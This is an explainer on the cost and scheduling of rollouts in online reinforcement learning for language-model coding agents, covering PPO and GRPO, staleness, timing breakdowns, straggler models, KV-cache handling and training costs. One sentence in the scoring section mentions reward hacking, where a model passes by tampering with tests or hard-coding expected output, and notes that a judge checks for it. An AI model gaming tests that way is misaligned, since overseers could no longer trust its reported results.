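# Rollout throughput in online reinforcement learning for LLM agents, and offline reinforcement learning as an alternative

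## How online reinforcement learning trains a language-model agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions behind high scores more likely. A large language model acts by writing text, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights according to the score. A language-model agent also acts on something outside itself. It runs shell commands, clicks through web pages or makes moves in a game, reads what comes back, and continues. Online reinforcement learning trains the agent on attempts made during training, most of them by a version of the model only a few weight updates old. Producing those attempts is slow. In one coding experiment in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on the hardware side of the problem, it took 81.8% of the running time. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this delay by learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts,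 but those recordings don't show what the updated model would do.

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. A language model's smallest actions are tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The *trainer* is the set of processes that compute gradients (the direction in which to adjust each weight) and update the policy.

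### One coding task, from bug report to weight update

Software repair is a common example because tests can score it automatically. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 72 billion parameters on 7,249 repair tasks from public Python repositories. Each task includes the text of a GitHub issue, a snapshot of the repository, and a test suite that the existing code fails.

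Suppose the issue reports that a date parser rejects 29 February. The *environment*, the program that the agent acts on, is then the repository with its files, installed packages and tests. It runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated container or virtual machine, so that a stray command can't damage anything outside it. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, every coding attempt keeps its own sandbox from start to finish because edited files and running processes must persist between commands. A single training step can need hundreds or thousands of sandboxes at once, so large systems run an *environment pool*, a service that creates sandboxes, keeps some ready, assigns them and reclaims them.

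The prompt contains the issue and a description of the tools. The model writes its first action, perhaps a sentence of reasoning and then a shell command that searches for the parser. In *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for agents, a driver program turns the message history into tokens, queries the generation server, extracts the tool call from the reply, runs it in the sandbox, and appends the output to the history. That output is called an *observation*, and an action and its observation make up a *turn*. On later turns the model opens the file, replaces a few lines, runs a test, reads the error and tries again. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, take 30 to 50 turns.

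An attempt normally ends when the model submits its work, but it can also end when the model runs out of turns or context, or when something crashes. The complete record of the prompt, the model's actions and the environment's responses, in order, is called a *trajectory*. The *rollout* is the stage of training in which the policy produces trajectories, though many papers also use the word for a single trajectory.

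The trainer then scores the attempt. In the production system behind *Sandman* (2026), it extracts a patch (the difference between the edited files and the original commit), applies it in a second, clean sandbox, and runs the tests there. Golubev and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, minus a penalty for attempts that take too many turns. Intermediate steps receive no reward, so forty turns of work may yield a single bit of information. That bit can be misleading, because a model can pass by tampering with the tests or hard-coding the expected output. The training run in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge to check passing attempts for such tricks.

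The trainer computes a gradient from a batch of scored trajectories, updates the weights and sends them to the generation servers, which then produce the next batch.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A generation server handles each request in two phases. *Prefill* processes the whole context in parallel and is limited by arithmetic speed. *Decode*, which is limited by memory bandwidth, then generates the reply one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. In both phases, the network computes intermediate results called "keys" and "values" for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The *KV cache* stores these results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the context for every new token.

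An agent keeps switching between prefill and decode, because each turn begins with an observation that the model has not yet read. If the server still holds the trajectory's cache, it processes only the new text; otherwise it reprocesses the entire history. *Prorsa* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports token counts over a training step. Prefill clustered near the start for mathematics problems, but for the two agent tasks it continued throughout and processed far more tokens than decode. Weight updates add more prefill, because cached results are valid only for the weights that computed them (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). When a trajectory carries over into the next step in Prorsa, the server must therefore prefill its entire history again.

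### From a reward to a gradient

Write $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with those weights, and $R(\tau)$ for the reward of a trajectory $\tau$. The aim is to maximise the average reward over the trajectories that the policy produces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

The trainer cannot differentiate through a test suite or a shell. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probability of the trajectory. That probability is a product, with one factor for each token the model wrote and one for each reply from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. In the form that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give for general actions, written here for tokens and without discounting,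 what remains is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)\right]$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token that the model wrote and $c_t$ is all the text before it. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ measures how much better the action or trajectory did than a baseline expectation. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. The baseline is there to reduce noise: if the policy already solves a task nine times out of ten, one more success is weak evidence that anything in that attempt deserves reinforcement.

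A trainer that has paid for a batch of trajectories would like to take several gradient steps on it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this with the plain objective often produces destructively large changes to the policy. Their remedy, PPO, starts from the *importance ratio*:

$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_\beta(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

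Here $\pi_\beta$ is the *behaviour policy*, the version of the model that generated the token. The ratio corrects for over- and under-representation. Suppose the behaviour policy chose a certain token half the time, and the current policy would choose it a tenth of the time. The old data then contains five times too many examples of that choice, and weighting each one by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 restores the proportion. PPO puts a limit on how far the ratio can influence the update:

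$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(r_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25 has a ratio of 1.25. This is above the ceiling of 1.2, so the clipped term is constant and the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient still lowers the probability. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Those policies were tiny networks, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about language models, but most current methods keep some version of the clip.

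### Grading attempts against each other

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward from the text so far. For a language model the critic is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the group supplies the baseline:

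$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in attempt $i$ receives the same advantage, and the rest of the objective is PPO's clipped form. The original version adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

Suppose the policy tries the date-parser task eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a pointless directory listing in a successful attempt gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the bug. Only averaging over many groups distinguishes the useful action from the useless one.

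If all eight attempts fail, the mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy gradient from the group is therefore zero, even though the run has used eight sandboxes and, at forty turns each, 320 turns of generation and tool calls. The gradient is also zero if all eight attempts succeed. If attempts succeed independently with probability 5%, all eight fail about 66% of the time, and even at 25%, about one group in ten fails completely.

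*DAPO* (2025), ByteDance and Tsinghua University's refinement of GRPO, addresses this by discarding groups that are all right or all wrong and sampling more until the batch is full. Adding that step to an otherwise complete recipe raised the score on a mathematics competition benchmark from 42 to 50. Every group left in the batch contributes to the gradient, but generating the discarded attempts still takes compute, and the share of problems with only correct answers grew during training.

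Using groups also causes delays, because the mean reward can't be computed until every attempt in the group ends. A single *straggler*, a trajectory that takes far longer than most of its batch, holds up the other seven. For this reason, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, return to a critic and make one attempt per prompt. Their method raised a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same clipping rule raised it to 27.0%. They also used the method to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so GRPO is common in agent training but is not the only serious choice.

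### Why each update ages the data

The expectation in the policy gradient is taken over trajectories from the current policy, $\pi_\theta$. Each weight update changes $\pi_\theta$ and therefore the distribution of trajectories to average over. For example, the model that Golubev and colleagues started from failed mainly because it wrote badly formatted commands, so its early trajectories are full of formatting errors. Once training has fixed this problem, those trajectories train the policy on mistakes it no longer makes and contain few examples of what it does when its commands work. An on-policy method therefore has to collect new trajectories from the environment as the policy changes.

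*Staleness*, also called policy lag or weight lag, is the number of weight updates between the policy that generated a sample and the policy being trained on it. It can build up within a single training step. The DAPO run generates 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, then splits the 8,192 results into 16 mini-batches and makes one update for each. By the last mini-batch, the policy is 15 updates newer than its data. DeepSeekMath makes one update per batch, so every ratio stays at 1 and the clip is never triggered.

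Even at zero staleness, the probability ratio is only nearly 1, because generation servers and trainers run different software and compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights. This difference is called *kernel mismatch*. The Beam team measured it just after a restart, with current weights on both sides and measures against the mismatch in place. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, was $8.7\times10^{-5}$ nats.

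Supervised fine-tuning avoids the ageing problem. It raises the probability of each token in a fixed set of example trajectories, averaging over the same set even as the weights change, so the trainer can reuse the examples for several passes. Golubev and colleagues started with this method. They ran the starting model ten times on their tasks, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed the tests, and fine-tuned on them once, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11% to 20%. Online reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. Not all of that second gain can be attributed to fresh data, because the online stage also learned from failures and later allowed longer contexts.

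Training is *on-policy* when the behaviour policy is the current policy, and *off-policy* when the data comes from an older or different one. Whether it is *online* or *offline* depends on something else, namely whether new trajectories keep arriving. Levine and colleagues reserve "offline" for training on a dataset that someone collected once and that never changes. A run can thus be online and off-policy at the same time, as large agent runs often are: their servers keep generating while the trainer updates, within a limit on staleness. Arranged by the age and origin of the data, the main options run from the strictest to the loosest:

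| Kind of training | Source of the trajectories | Staleness | New trajectories during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly on-policy | The current policy | 0 | Yes |
| Several updates per batch | The policy at the start of the step | Rises within the step, then resets | Yes |
| Asynchronous | Recent versions, sometimes several within one trajectory | Usually up to a set limit | Yes |
| Offline, own data | The policy before training began | Rises with every update | No |
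| Offline, outside data | Another model, or people | No meaningful count | No |

DeepSeekMath provides a fairly clean test of how much it matters how fresh the training data is. It compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, one using answers from the initial model and the other using answers from the current model. The two runs performed about equally early on, when the current model still closely resembled the initial one. Later, the run with fresh answers pulled clearly ahead on both benchmarks. The experiment used a small model and short mathematics problems, which are very different from forty-turn repair jobs, but the timing of the gap fits the theory, since recorded data worked about as well as fresh data until the policy had moved away from it.

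## Where the time goes in a training step

When the stages of training run one after another, a step takes as long as all of them together. Gholipour and colleagues divide each step into four parts and add up the steps of a run:

$$T_{\text{total}}=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(T_{\text{roll}}^{(t)}+T_{\text{rew}}^{(t)}+T_{\text{upd}}^{(t)}+T_{\text{sync}}^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, and the four terms are, in order, the times for rollout, scoring, the weight update, and the transfer of new weights to the generation servers. For an agent, rollout time includes generating text, starting the sandboxes, running the model's commands in them, and waiting for the last trajectory to finish.

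### Timing a coding agent

Gao and colleagues timed this loop while training the open model Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench tasks, using 32 Nvidia H800 GPUs and a batch size of 128. Five steps without failures averaged 366 seconds each. Text generation took 197 seconds (54%), training took 84 seconds (23%) and starting the environments took 53 seconds (15%). The remaining time, about 30 seconds, went to tool calls, scoring and other work.

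Suppose new software made generation twice as fast. It would save 98 seconds, so the step would shrink from 366 seconds to about 267. That is a speedup of only 1.37, because the other 169 seconds stay as they were. Even instantaneous generation would make the step no more than 2.2 times as fast. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is that speeding up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$ gives

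$$\text{speedup}=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Gao and colleagues also timed five steps in which environments failed. These steps averaged 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the rollout time. The system starts an environment by downloading a container image and launching it. When hundreds of sandboxes start together, the downloads saturate the network and the launches compete for processors and disks. In production, some environments took hundreds of seconds to start. Faster generation hardly helps a step like this, because generation took at most 22% of the rollout time. Halving that time would speed up the whole step by a factor of less than 1.12.

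In the production system, such failures affected about one step in ten. At that rate the average step in the small test would rise from 366 to about 381 seconds, an increase of 4%. Routine start-up, at 53 seconds in every step, costs more than three times as much as these occasional failures. (The frequency comes from a much larger cluster than the timings, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Scoring took little time but occupied a good deal of hardware. In a run with the same model, tasks and batch size, Gao and colleagues reserved four of the 32 GPUs for a second language model that scored the trajectories. Those four GPUs averaged 7.4% utilisation because they were idle until trajectories finished.

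The time needed to send out new weights depends on the model's size and the network. Qwen3-8B's weights occupy 15 gigabytes, and moving them between clusters took 6.9 seconds over Ethernet and 5.5 over InfiniBand, a faster kind of network. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the times were 29.6 and 9.4 seconds. When the trainer instead wrote the larger model's weights to an intermediate store over Ethernet and the servers then fetched them, the two transfers took 157 seconds in total. A step that waited for both would lose more time than the small test spent on training. Messages between the model and its environments took an average of 0.02 seconds per call, or less than a second over forty turns.

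### Does generation always dominate?

Gao and colleagues present their breakdown as a correction to earlier systems papers, which assumed that generation takes up nearly all of a step's time. Other measurements vary widely. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an asynchronous training system built at the Chinese company Meituan, cites earlier work in which rollout takes 50–80% of a step's time. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's technical report on two large agent models, breaks down cost instead of running time.

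| Source | Workload | What the share measures | Rollout's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Coding agent, steps without failures | Time | At least 68%, including 15% for start-up |
| Gholipour and colleagues, own runs | Requests from production traffic; a variant with longer reasoning | Time | 49%; 58% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, citing earlier work | Reasoning models | Time | About 70%, 85% and over 90% |
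| *PEARL* | Coding agent, 32 GPUs for rollout and 8 for training | Time | 81.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, citing earlier work | Language models in general | Time | 50–80% |
| *MiMo-V2.6*, larger model | Mixed agent tasks | Cost | 43.8% |

Output length explains part of the spread. In Gholipour and colleagues' runs, rollout's share rose by nine percentage points when responses included longer reasoning. They attribute their low figures to the short responses typical of production traffic. Reports of over 90% come from workloads with long outputs.

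The division of GPUs between rollout and training also affects rollout's share of the time, though less than one might expect. *PEARL* used 8 GPUs for training throughout its experiment. With 16 GPUs generating rollouts, that stage took 5.7 times as long as training, or 85% of the two combined. With 32, it took 4.5 times as long, or 81.8%, the figure in the table. Going from 16 rollout GPUs to 24 cut rollout time by 10.3%, whereas perfect scaling would have cut it by a third.

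The extra GPUs help less than expected because each worker (here, a small set of GPUs running one copy of the model) reads all the weights from memory at every decoding step, however many trajectories it is handling. Doubling the number of workers halves the trajectories per worker but doesn't shorten those reads. *PEARL* estimates that even with unlimited GPUs, and so one worker per trajectory, rollout would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for training. This estimate is optimistic because it uses the duration of an average trajectory, while a batch has to wait for its slowest one.

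Xiaomi reports a quite different split for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Training accounted for 43.5% of the cost, rollout for almost exactly the same share, and grading for the remaining 12.7%. Three features of the run help explain this. The trainer processes very long sequences, at 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. A batch of about 25,000 attempts keeps the generation GPUs busy, and attempts that are unfinished when a batch is complete carry over into the next step, so few GPUs sit idle waiting for slow attempts. Finally, for many coding tasks, a second agent reads the patches, runs its own tests and ranks the successful attempts, which costs far more than running a test suite once.

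Rollout as a whole took the most time in every one of these measurements, but in Xiaomi's run it led by only 0.3 percentage points. Text generation alone took just over half of Gao and colleagues' clean step, and in their failing steps it took less time than starting the environments, so generation doesn't always dominate. The claim that it does fits best where it originated, in training reasoning models that write long answers and make few tool calls.

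### Prefill and decode take different shares

Generation consists of prefill and decode, and their token counts are a poor guide to how long each takes. *PEARL* measured a stretch of rollout in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model in the same family, worked on SWE-bench tasks. Prefill handled 96.7% of the tokens in 26.5% of the time, while decode produced the other 3.3% in 73.5% of the time. A decoded token therefore took about 80 times as long as a prefilled one. Prefill also slowed decoding, because each new observation interrupted the decoding of other trajectories on the same GPUs.

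Gao and colleagues compared two Nvidia H800 GPUs with six H20s, which cost about the same in total. An H800 costs 2.85 times as much as an H20 and has nearly seven times the arithmetic speed, but slightly less memory bandwidth. In FrozenLake, a grid game lasting 20 to 100 turns, the H800s took 2% to 47% less time than the H20s, depending on the batch size. On mathematics problems with fewer than five turns, the H20s took 21% to 51% less time than the H800s.

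*PEARL* reports that decode used nearly three quarters of the time on SWE-bench tasks, which take dozens of turns. This is a counterexample to Gao and colleagues' conclusion that prefill dominates tasks with many turns. The two tests used different models and tasks, and the length of each action and observation matters as well as the number of turns. An operator would need to time both phases on the actual workload before buying chips for either.

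### What stragglers cost

A simple model shows how much capacity a synchronous rollout can waste. Suppose 128 trajectories start together, each with its own slot on a generation server, and the step waits for all of them to finish. Their durations are independent and exponentially distributed with mean $m$, so most are shorter than average and a few are much longer.

The exponential distribution has no memory: however long a trajectory has been running, its expected remaining time is still $m$. When $k$ trajectories are running, the first of them to finish does so after $m/k$ on average. Adding up the waits gives the expected time until the last one ends:

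$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]=m\left(\frac{1}{128}+\frac{1}{127}+\dots+\frac{1}{2}+1\right)\approx5.43\,m$$

Each slot is busy for $m$ on average, but the rollout lasts $5.43m$, so slots are busy about 18% of the time. Half the trajectories finish within the first $0.69m$. For the last $2.45m$, which is 45% of the rollout, at most six are still running.

The result assumes that a trajectory runs at the same speed however many others share the server, that no new trajectory starts in a free slot, and that a slot counts as busy while its trajectory waits for a tool. Real servers decode each trajectory somewhat faster as the batch empties, and limits on turns and context length cut off the longest trajectories. Both effects make the waste smaller than predicted.

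Real durations can also be more uneven than the exponential distribution allows. Hu and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile response was more than ten times as long as the median, both on an open mathematics dataset and in a production workload, compared with 6.6 times in an exponential distribution. Gao and colleagues studied a production run that trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on more than 3,000 GPUs. The longest response in a step was five to nine times the mean, which is within the range expected from an exponential distribution. But the largest number of turns stayed above 40 times the mean, far more than that distribution would produce in a batch of practical size.

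The same model helps explain why adding GPUs speeds up the rollout so little. Suppose the server has only 32 slots for the 128 trajectories and gives each free slot to the next one waiting. All 32 slots stay busy until the queue empties after about $3m$, and the last 32 trajectories take another $4.06m$ to finish. The rollout lasts $7.06m$, and the slots are busy 57% of the time. Quadrupling the slots to 128 shortens the rollout by only 23%, because spare slots do not speed up the last few trajectories.

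The longest attempt in a batch tends to take longer as the batch grows. With the 25,088 attempts in one of Xiaomi's steps, the longest has an expected duration of $10.7m$. If each attempt had its own slot and the step waited for all of them, slots would be busy only 9% of the time. Mixing tasks makes the idle time worse. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the average duration of an attempt varied by a factor of 66 across 25 sources of training tasks.

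Hu and colleagues distinguish two forms of idle capacity. Some slots are empty on a device that is still working on a long trajectory, while other devices have finished all their work and are waiting for the slowest device. Waiting can also build up turn by turn. Gao and colleagues report that a rollout takes up to 21.3% longer than the ideal if the servers hold back each turn until every environment has replied. Their scheduler instead lets each trajectory advance separately.

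Even with that scheduler, and with generation and training overlapping, steps in their production run took up to an hour and a half. The training GPUs were idle for up to 62% of a step because too few trajectories had finished. Eliminating that wait would, at best, have shortened training by 22%. The cluster had five generation GPUs for every training GPU, so the idle GPUs were a minority.

### What one public run cost

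Xiaomi published a live dashboard while training MiMo-V2.6, and 爱范儿's *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news report, recorded its figures on 17 September 2026. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 trajectories. The Pro model, with 1.02 trillion parameters, had completed 12 steps, and the Flash model, with 310 billion, 17. Training both cost about $30,900 an hour in total.

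| | Pro, step 12 | Flash, step 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | About 301,000 | About 426,000 |
| Tokens | 25.1 billion | 40.5 billion |
| Cost so far | $806,349 | $354,499 |
| Tokens per trajectory | 83,000 | 95,000 |
| Cost per trajectory | $2.70 | $0.80 |
| Cost per million tokens | $32 | $9 |

The last three rows come from dividing figures in the other rows. If Pro's final cost shares also held at step 12, its $2.70 per attempt consisted of about $1.17 for rollout, $1.17 for training and $0.34 for grading. A group of 16 attempts at one task cost about $43.

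These prices are per trajectory used in training, and they are higher than the price per attempt. Like DAPO, the run discards and replaces groups whose attempts all pass or all fail. The bill includes the discarded attempts, but the count of 301,000 does not, because it covers only the 12 full batches.

The cost per trajectory also rose during the run. *MiMo-V2.6* gives a total of $2.6 million for Pro over 30 steps, so the last 18 steps cost about $100,000 each, up from $67,000 for each of the first 12. Longer attempts probably explain much of the increase. Xiaomi's report gives 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt, well above the dashboard's early average, although the two may count tokens differently. A budget extrapolated from the first few steps of an agent run can be much too low.

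Breakdowns add time that the formula for step time leaves out. Faulty GPU memory, a network failure that cut off the grader and a crash in the cluster for cybersecurity tasks all interrupted Xiaomi's runs. The workload also caused some interruptions, such as when memory ran out during training. Even after the repair, a restart is slow because no attempts are already under way. In Xiaomi's profiling, collecting the first batch after startup took about 1.8 times as long as collecting a batch in continuous operation.

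### The cost of reaching a target quality

Trajectories per hour and dollars per trajectory measure how quickly and cheaply a system produces data, but not how much the model learns from it. If a change makes each step 1.5 times as fast but also makes the data staler or less varied, so that the model needs 60% more steps, training takes 1.6/1.5 ≈ 1.07 times as long as before.

Gholipour and colleagues therefore define rollout efficiency by the resources needed to reach a chosen level of quality $Q^*$, such as a score on tasks kept out of training. $C_S(Q^*)$ is the amount strategy $S$ uses before the model first reaches that level. The best strategy minimises this amount, and a strategy that never reaches $Q^*$ doesn't qualify, however little it uses. The amount can be measured in hours, tokens or dollars, but these are not interchangeable, since a method can save tokens and still take longer.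 They recommend accelerator-hours (one GPU or similar chip running for one hour) as the common measure.

A system can reduce this time by finishing the same rollouts sooner, through better scheduling or faster decoding, or by needing fewer of them, for example by skipping tasks the model always solves. A change that helps one can harm the other, so a fair test has to measure both. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported gains in both execution and learning efficiency. The other 68 may well reduce the total time too, but their published results don't establish it, and a reader can't multiply a speedup from one paper by a saving in samples from another.

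In Xiaomi's two reinforcement learning runs, Flash cost less than a third as much per trajectory as Pro, but training either model to the mid-sixties on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, cost roughly the same. Flash went from 48.7 to 65.7 for $0.9 million. Pro started at 58.4 and had reached 63.7 by step 12, for $0.8 million. Pro later rose to 72.6, a score Flash never reached. The comparison is rough because scores fluctuated between checkpoints, and it leaves out the cost of pre-training, which gave Pro its head start.

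Spending more time on one stage can also be worthwhile if it saves time in others. Xiaomi trained Flash on coding tasks alone, once with the agent that ranks successful attempts and once without it. Without the ranking, attempts quickly grew longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the success rate stopped improving steadily. With it, the number of turns stayed roughly constant and the success rate kept rising through step 52. The ranking adds to $T_{\text{rew}}$ in every step, but it limits the growth of $T_{\text{roll}}$ and $T_{\text{upd}}$ in later steps. Xiaomi didn't report how long each run took to reach a common score, so we can't tell how much time the ranking saved overall.

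A system can accept older data to keep its GPUs busy, but training may then take longer. Gao and colleagues found that when they let trajectories lag two model versions behind instead of one, scores improved faster at first, but the run took slightly longer to reach its target.

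## Scheduling generation and tool calls within a rollout

Better scheduling within a synchronous rollout can save a good deal of time without making any trajectory staler, because the weights stay fixed while the rollout runs. In tests with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues let each environment advance at its own pace, scored trajectories as they finished and moved the scoring off the training cluster. These changes raised throughput by a factor of 1.40 to 2.40, although training still waited for the whole rollout to end.

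### One controller for each environment

The simplest scheduler runs all agents in lockstep. It generates one action for every agent, sends the actions to the environments, waits for the slowest reply and then starts the next turn. Let $g$ be the time needed to generate an action and $e_{ik}$ the time that environment $i$ takes to answer on turn $k$. The rollout then takes

$$T_{\text{lockstep}}=\sum_{k}\left(g+\max_i e_{ik}\right)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad T_{\text{separate}}=\max_i\sum_{k}\left(g+e_{ik}\right)$$

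The two times are equal if the same agent is slowest on every turn. Otherwise lockstep takes longer, and the gap is widest when different agents have slow calls on different turns.

Suppose three agents share a server. Each needs 10 seconds to write an action, most tool calls take 5 seconds, and each agent makes one slow call. In this timeline one character stands for 5 seconds, with G for generation, T for a tool call and a dot for waiting:

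```
Lockstep
A  GGT....GGTTTTTTTTGGT......
B  GGT....GGT.......GGTTTTTTT
C  GGTTTTTGGT

Separate
A  GGTGGTTTTTTTTGGT
B  GGTGGTGGTTTTTTT
C  GGTTTTTGGT
```

Lockstep takes 130 seconds and separate scheduling takes 80. (The example assumes that an agent generates text equally fast however many others share the server.)

RollArt, the system that Gao and colleagues built, gives every environment its own controller, a small program that carries one trajectory from start to finish. The controllers send their generation requests to a shared proxy, which distributes them among the generation servers. In simplified form:

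```
controller(task):
    env = await start_sandbox(task)
    history = [task.prompt]
    while not finished(history):
        action = await proxy.generate(history)
        observation = await env.run(action)
        history += [action, observation]
    reward = await score(history)
    buffer.add(history, reward)

generation_server():
    repeat:
        accept new requests and cancel unwanted ones
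        advance the active requests by one model step
        for each completed action: wake its controller
```

At each `await`, a controller pauses without blocking the others. When the server finishes generating an action, a callback (a function that the controller registered in advance) returns the action to the controller. The server then continues with other requests, so it never waits for a tool. A finished trajectory goes straight to scoring while the rest are still running.

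To isolate the effect of separate scheduling, Gao and colleagues added artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn to the environments. Separate scheduling was 1.23 times as fast as lockstep when the standard deviation of the delays was 1 second, and 2.27 times as fast when it was 10 seconds. The overhead of up to 21.3% that they measured on coding tasks corresponds to the lower end of this speedup range. The larger gain applies to environments whose response times vary widely.

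### Rollout as a separate service

*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moves the whole rollout out of the training program. The trainer sends a task to a server over HTTP and gets back a finished trajectory with its reward. Inside the server, one pool of workers starts sandboxes, a second runs the agents and a third scores the results. Each pool has its own queue, and a job moves from one pool to the next, whereas in RollArt one controller handles each job throughout.

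The three stages have separate pools of workers because they need different resources. Starting a sandbox depends mostly on disks and the network, and running an agent depends on GPUs. Scoring can take milliseconds for a mathematics answer or several minutes for a full test suite. With separate pools, an operator can add scoring workers for a slow test suite without enlarging the other pools. Each job's timer stops while the job is in a queue, so a busy server doesn't cause an attempt to time out.

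Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time while training a 14-billion-parameter model on 8 H100 GPUs. The complete system processed 0.37 task instances per second. When it assigned each generation server the same number of tasks instead of balancing the load as usual, throughput fell to 0.25 and GPU utilisation fell from 78% to 42%. Throughput was 0.29 with a slower connection to the shell, and 0.30 when the system waited for every job to finish.

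The standard shell tool sent each command through tmux, a program that manages terminal sessions, and took an average of 0.78 seconds per action. A direct connection cut this to 0.42 seconds, which saves about 14 seconds over forty actions.

Attempts at the same task also repeat each other's work, such as cloning the same repository, building the same code and running the same tests. *TVCACHE* (2026) avoids some of this repetition by reusing tool results. But a command's output depends on what happened before it. If an agent prints a file, patches it and prints it again, the second output must differ from the first. TVCACHE therefore stores each result with a representation of the sandbox's state and reuses it only where the state matches.

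### What to do with the KV cache while a tool runs

During a tool call, the agent's KV cache sits unused in GPU memory. The server can keep it there, delete it, or move it to cheaper storage.

Keeping the cache makes the next turn fast but takes up a lot of memory. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026), a study of caching for agents, found that requests accumulated between 9,000 and 374,000 tokens of context. For the model GLM-4.7, that is 3 to 134 gigabytes of cache per request. An H800 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, some of which holds the model's weights, so the cache for the longest of these contexts would not fit on one.

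If the server deletes the cache, it has to process the whole history again. Suppose a prompt has $p$ tokens and each observation adds $d$ more. Ignoring the model's own short actions, the prefill over $n$ turns is

$$np+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d\ \text{ tokens without a cache, and}\qquad p+(n-1)\,d\ \text{ with one.}$$

For a rollout of 40 turns with a 4,000-token prompt and 1,000-token observations, the cache cuts prefill from 940,000 tokens to 43,000, a reduction of more than 95%. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on storing these caches, reports that agents in real workloads typically reuse over 95% of their context from one round to the next.

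Moving the cache avoids both problems if it returns in time. *TripleKV* predicts how long a tool call will take and brings the agent's cache back into the host computer's main memory before the call ends (*TripleKV* (2026)). It uses main memory because, if the prediction is wrong, a cache on the GPU would take up scarce space. But main memory can also be scarce in reinforcement learning. *DualPath* notes that many systems keep the optimiser's data there during rollout, so it stores the caches on solid-state drives.

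The right choice depends on how long the tool will run, which is hard to predict. *Capture the lifecycle* found that successive tool calls within the same request often differ widely in length, so the last call is a poor guide to the next. It proposes revising the decision as the request proceeds.

### Sending each request to the right server

A cache is only useful if the next request reaches the server that holds it, so ProRL Agent assigns all turns of a task to one server. New attempts at a task share its prompt, so a server that has already processed that prompt can reuse the result for them too.

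However, routing purely by location can overload a server, and routing purely by load loses the cache. *Reducing Rollout Bottlenecks in Reinforcement Learning with NVIDIA Dynamo* (NVIDIA, 2026) notes that equal numbers of requests aren't equal amounts of work, because one request may need a short answer and another a long stretch of coding. Dynamo, a routing layer between the training framework and the generation servers, weighs cache reuse against load. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a page of NVIDIA's Dynamo documentation, Cognition used Dynamo to train its coding model SWE-1.7.

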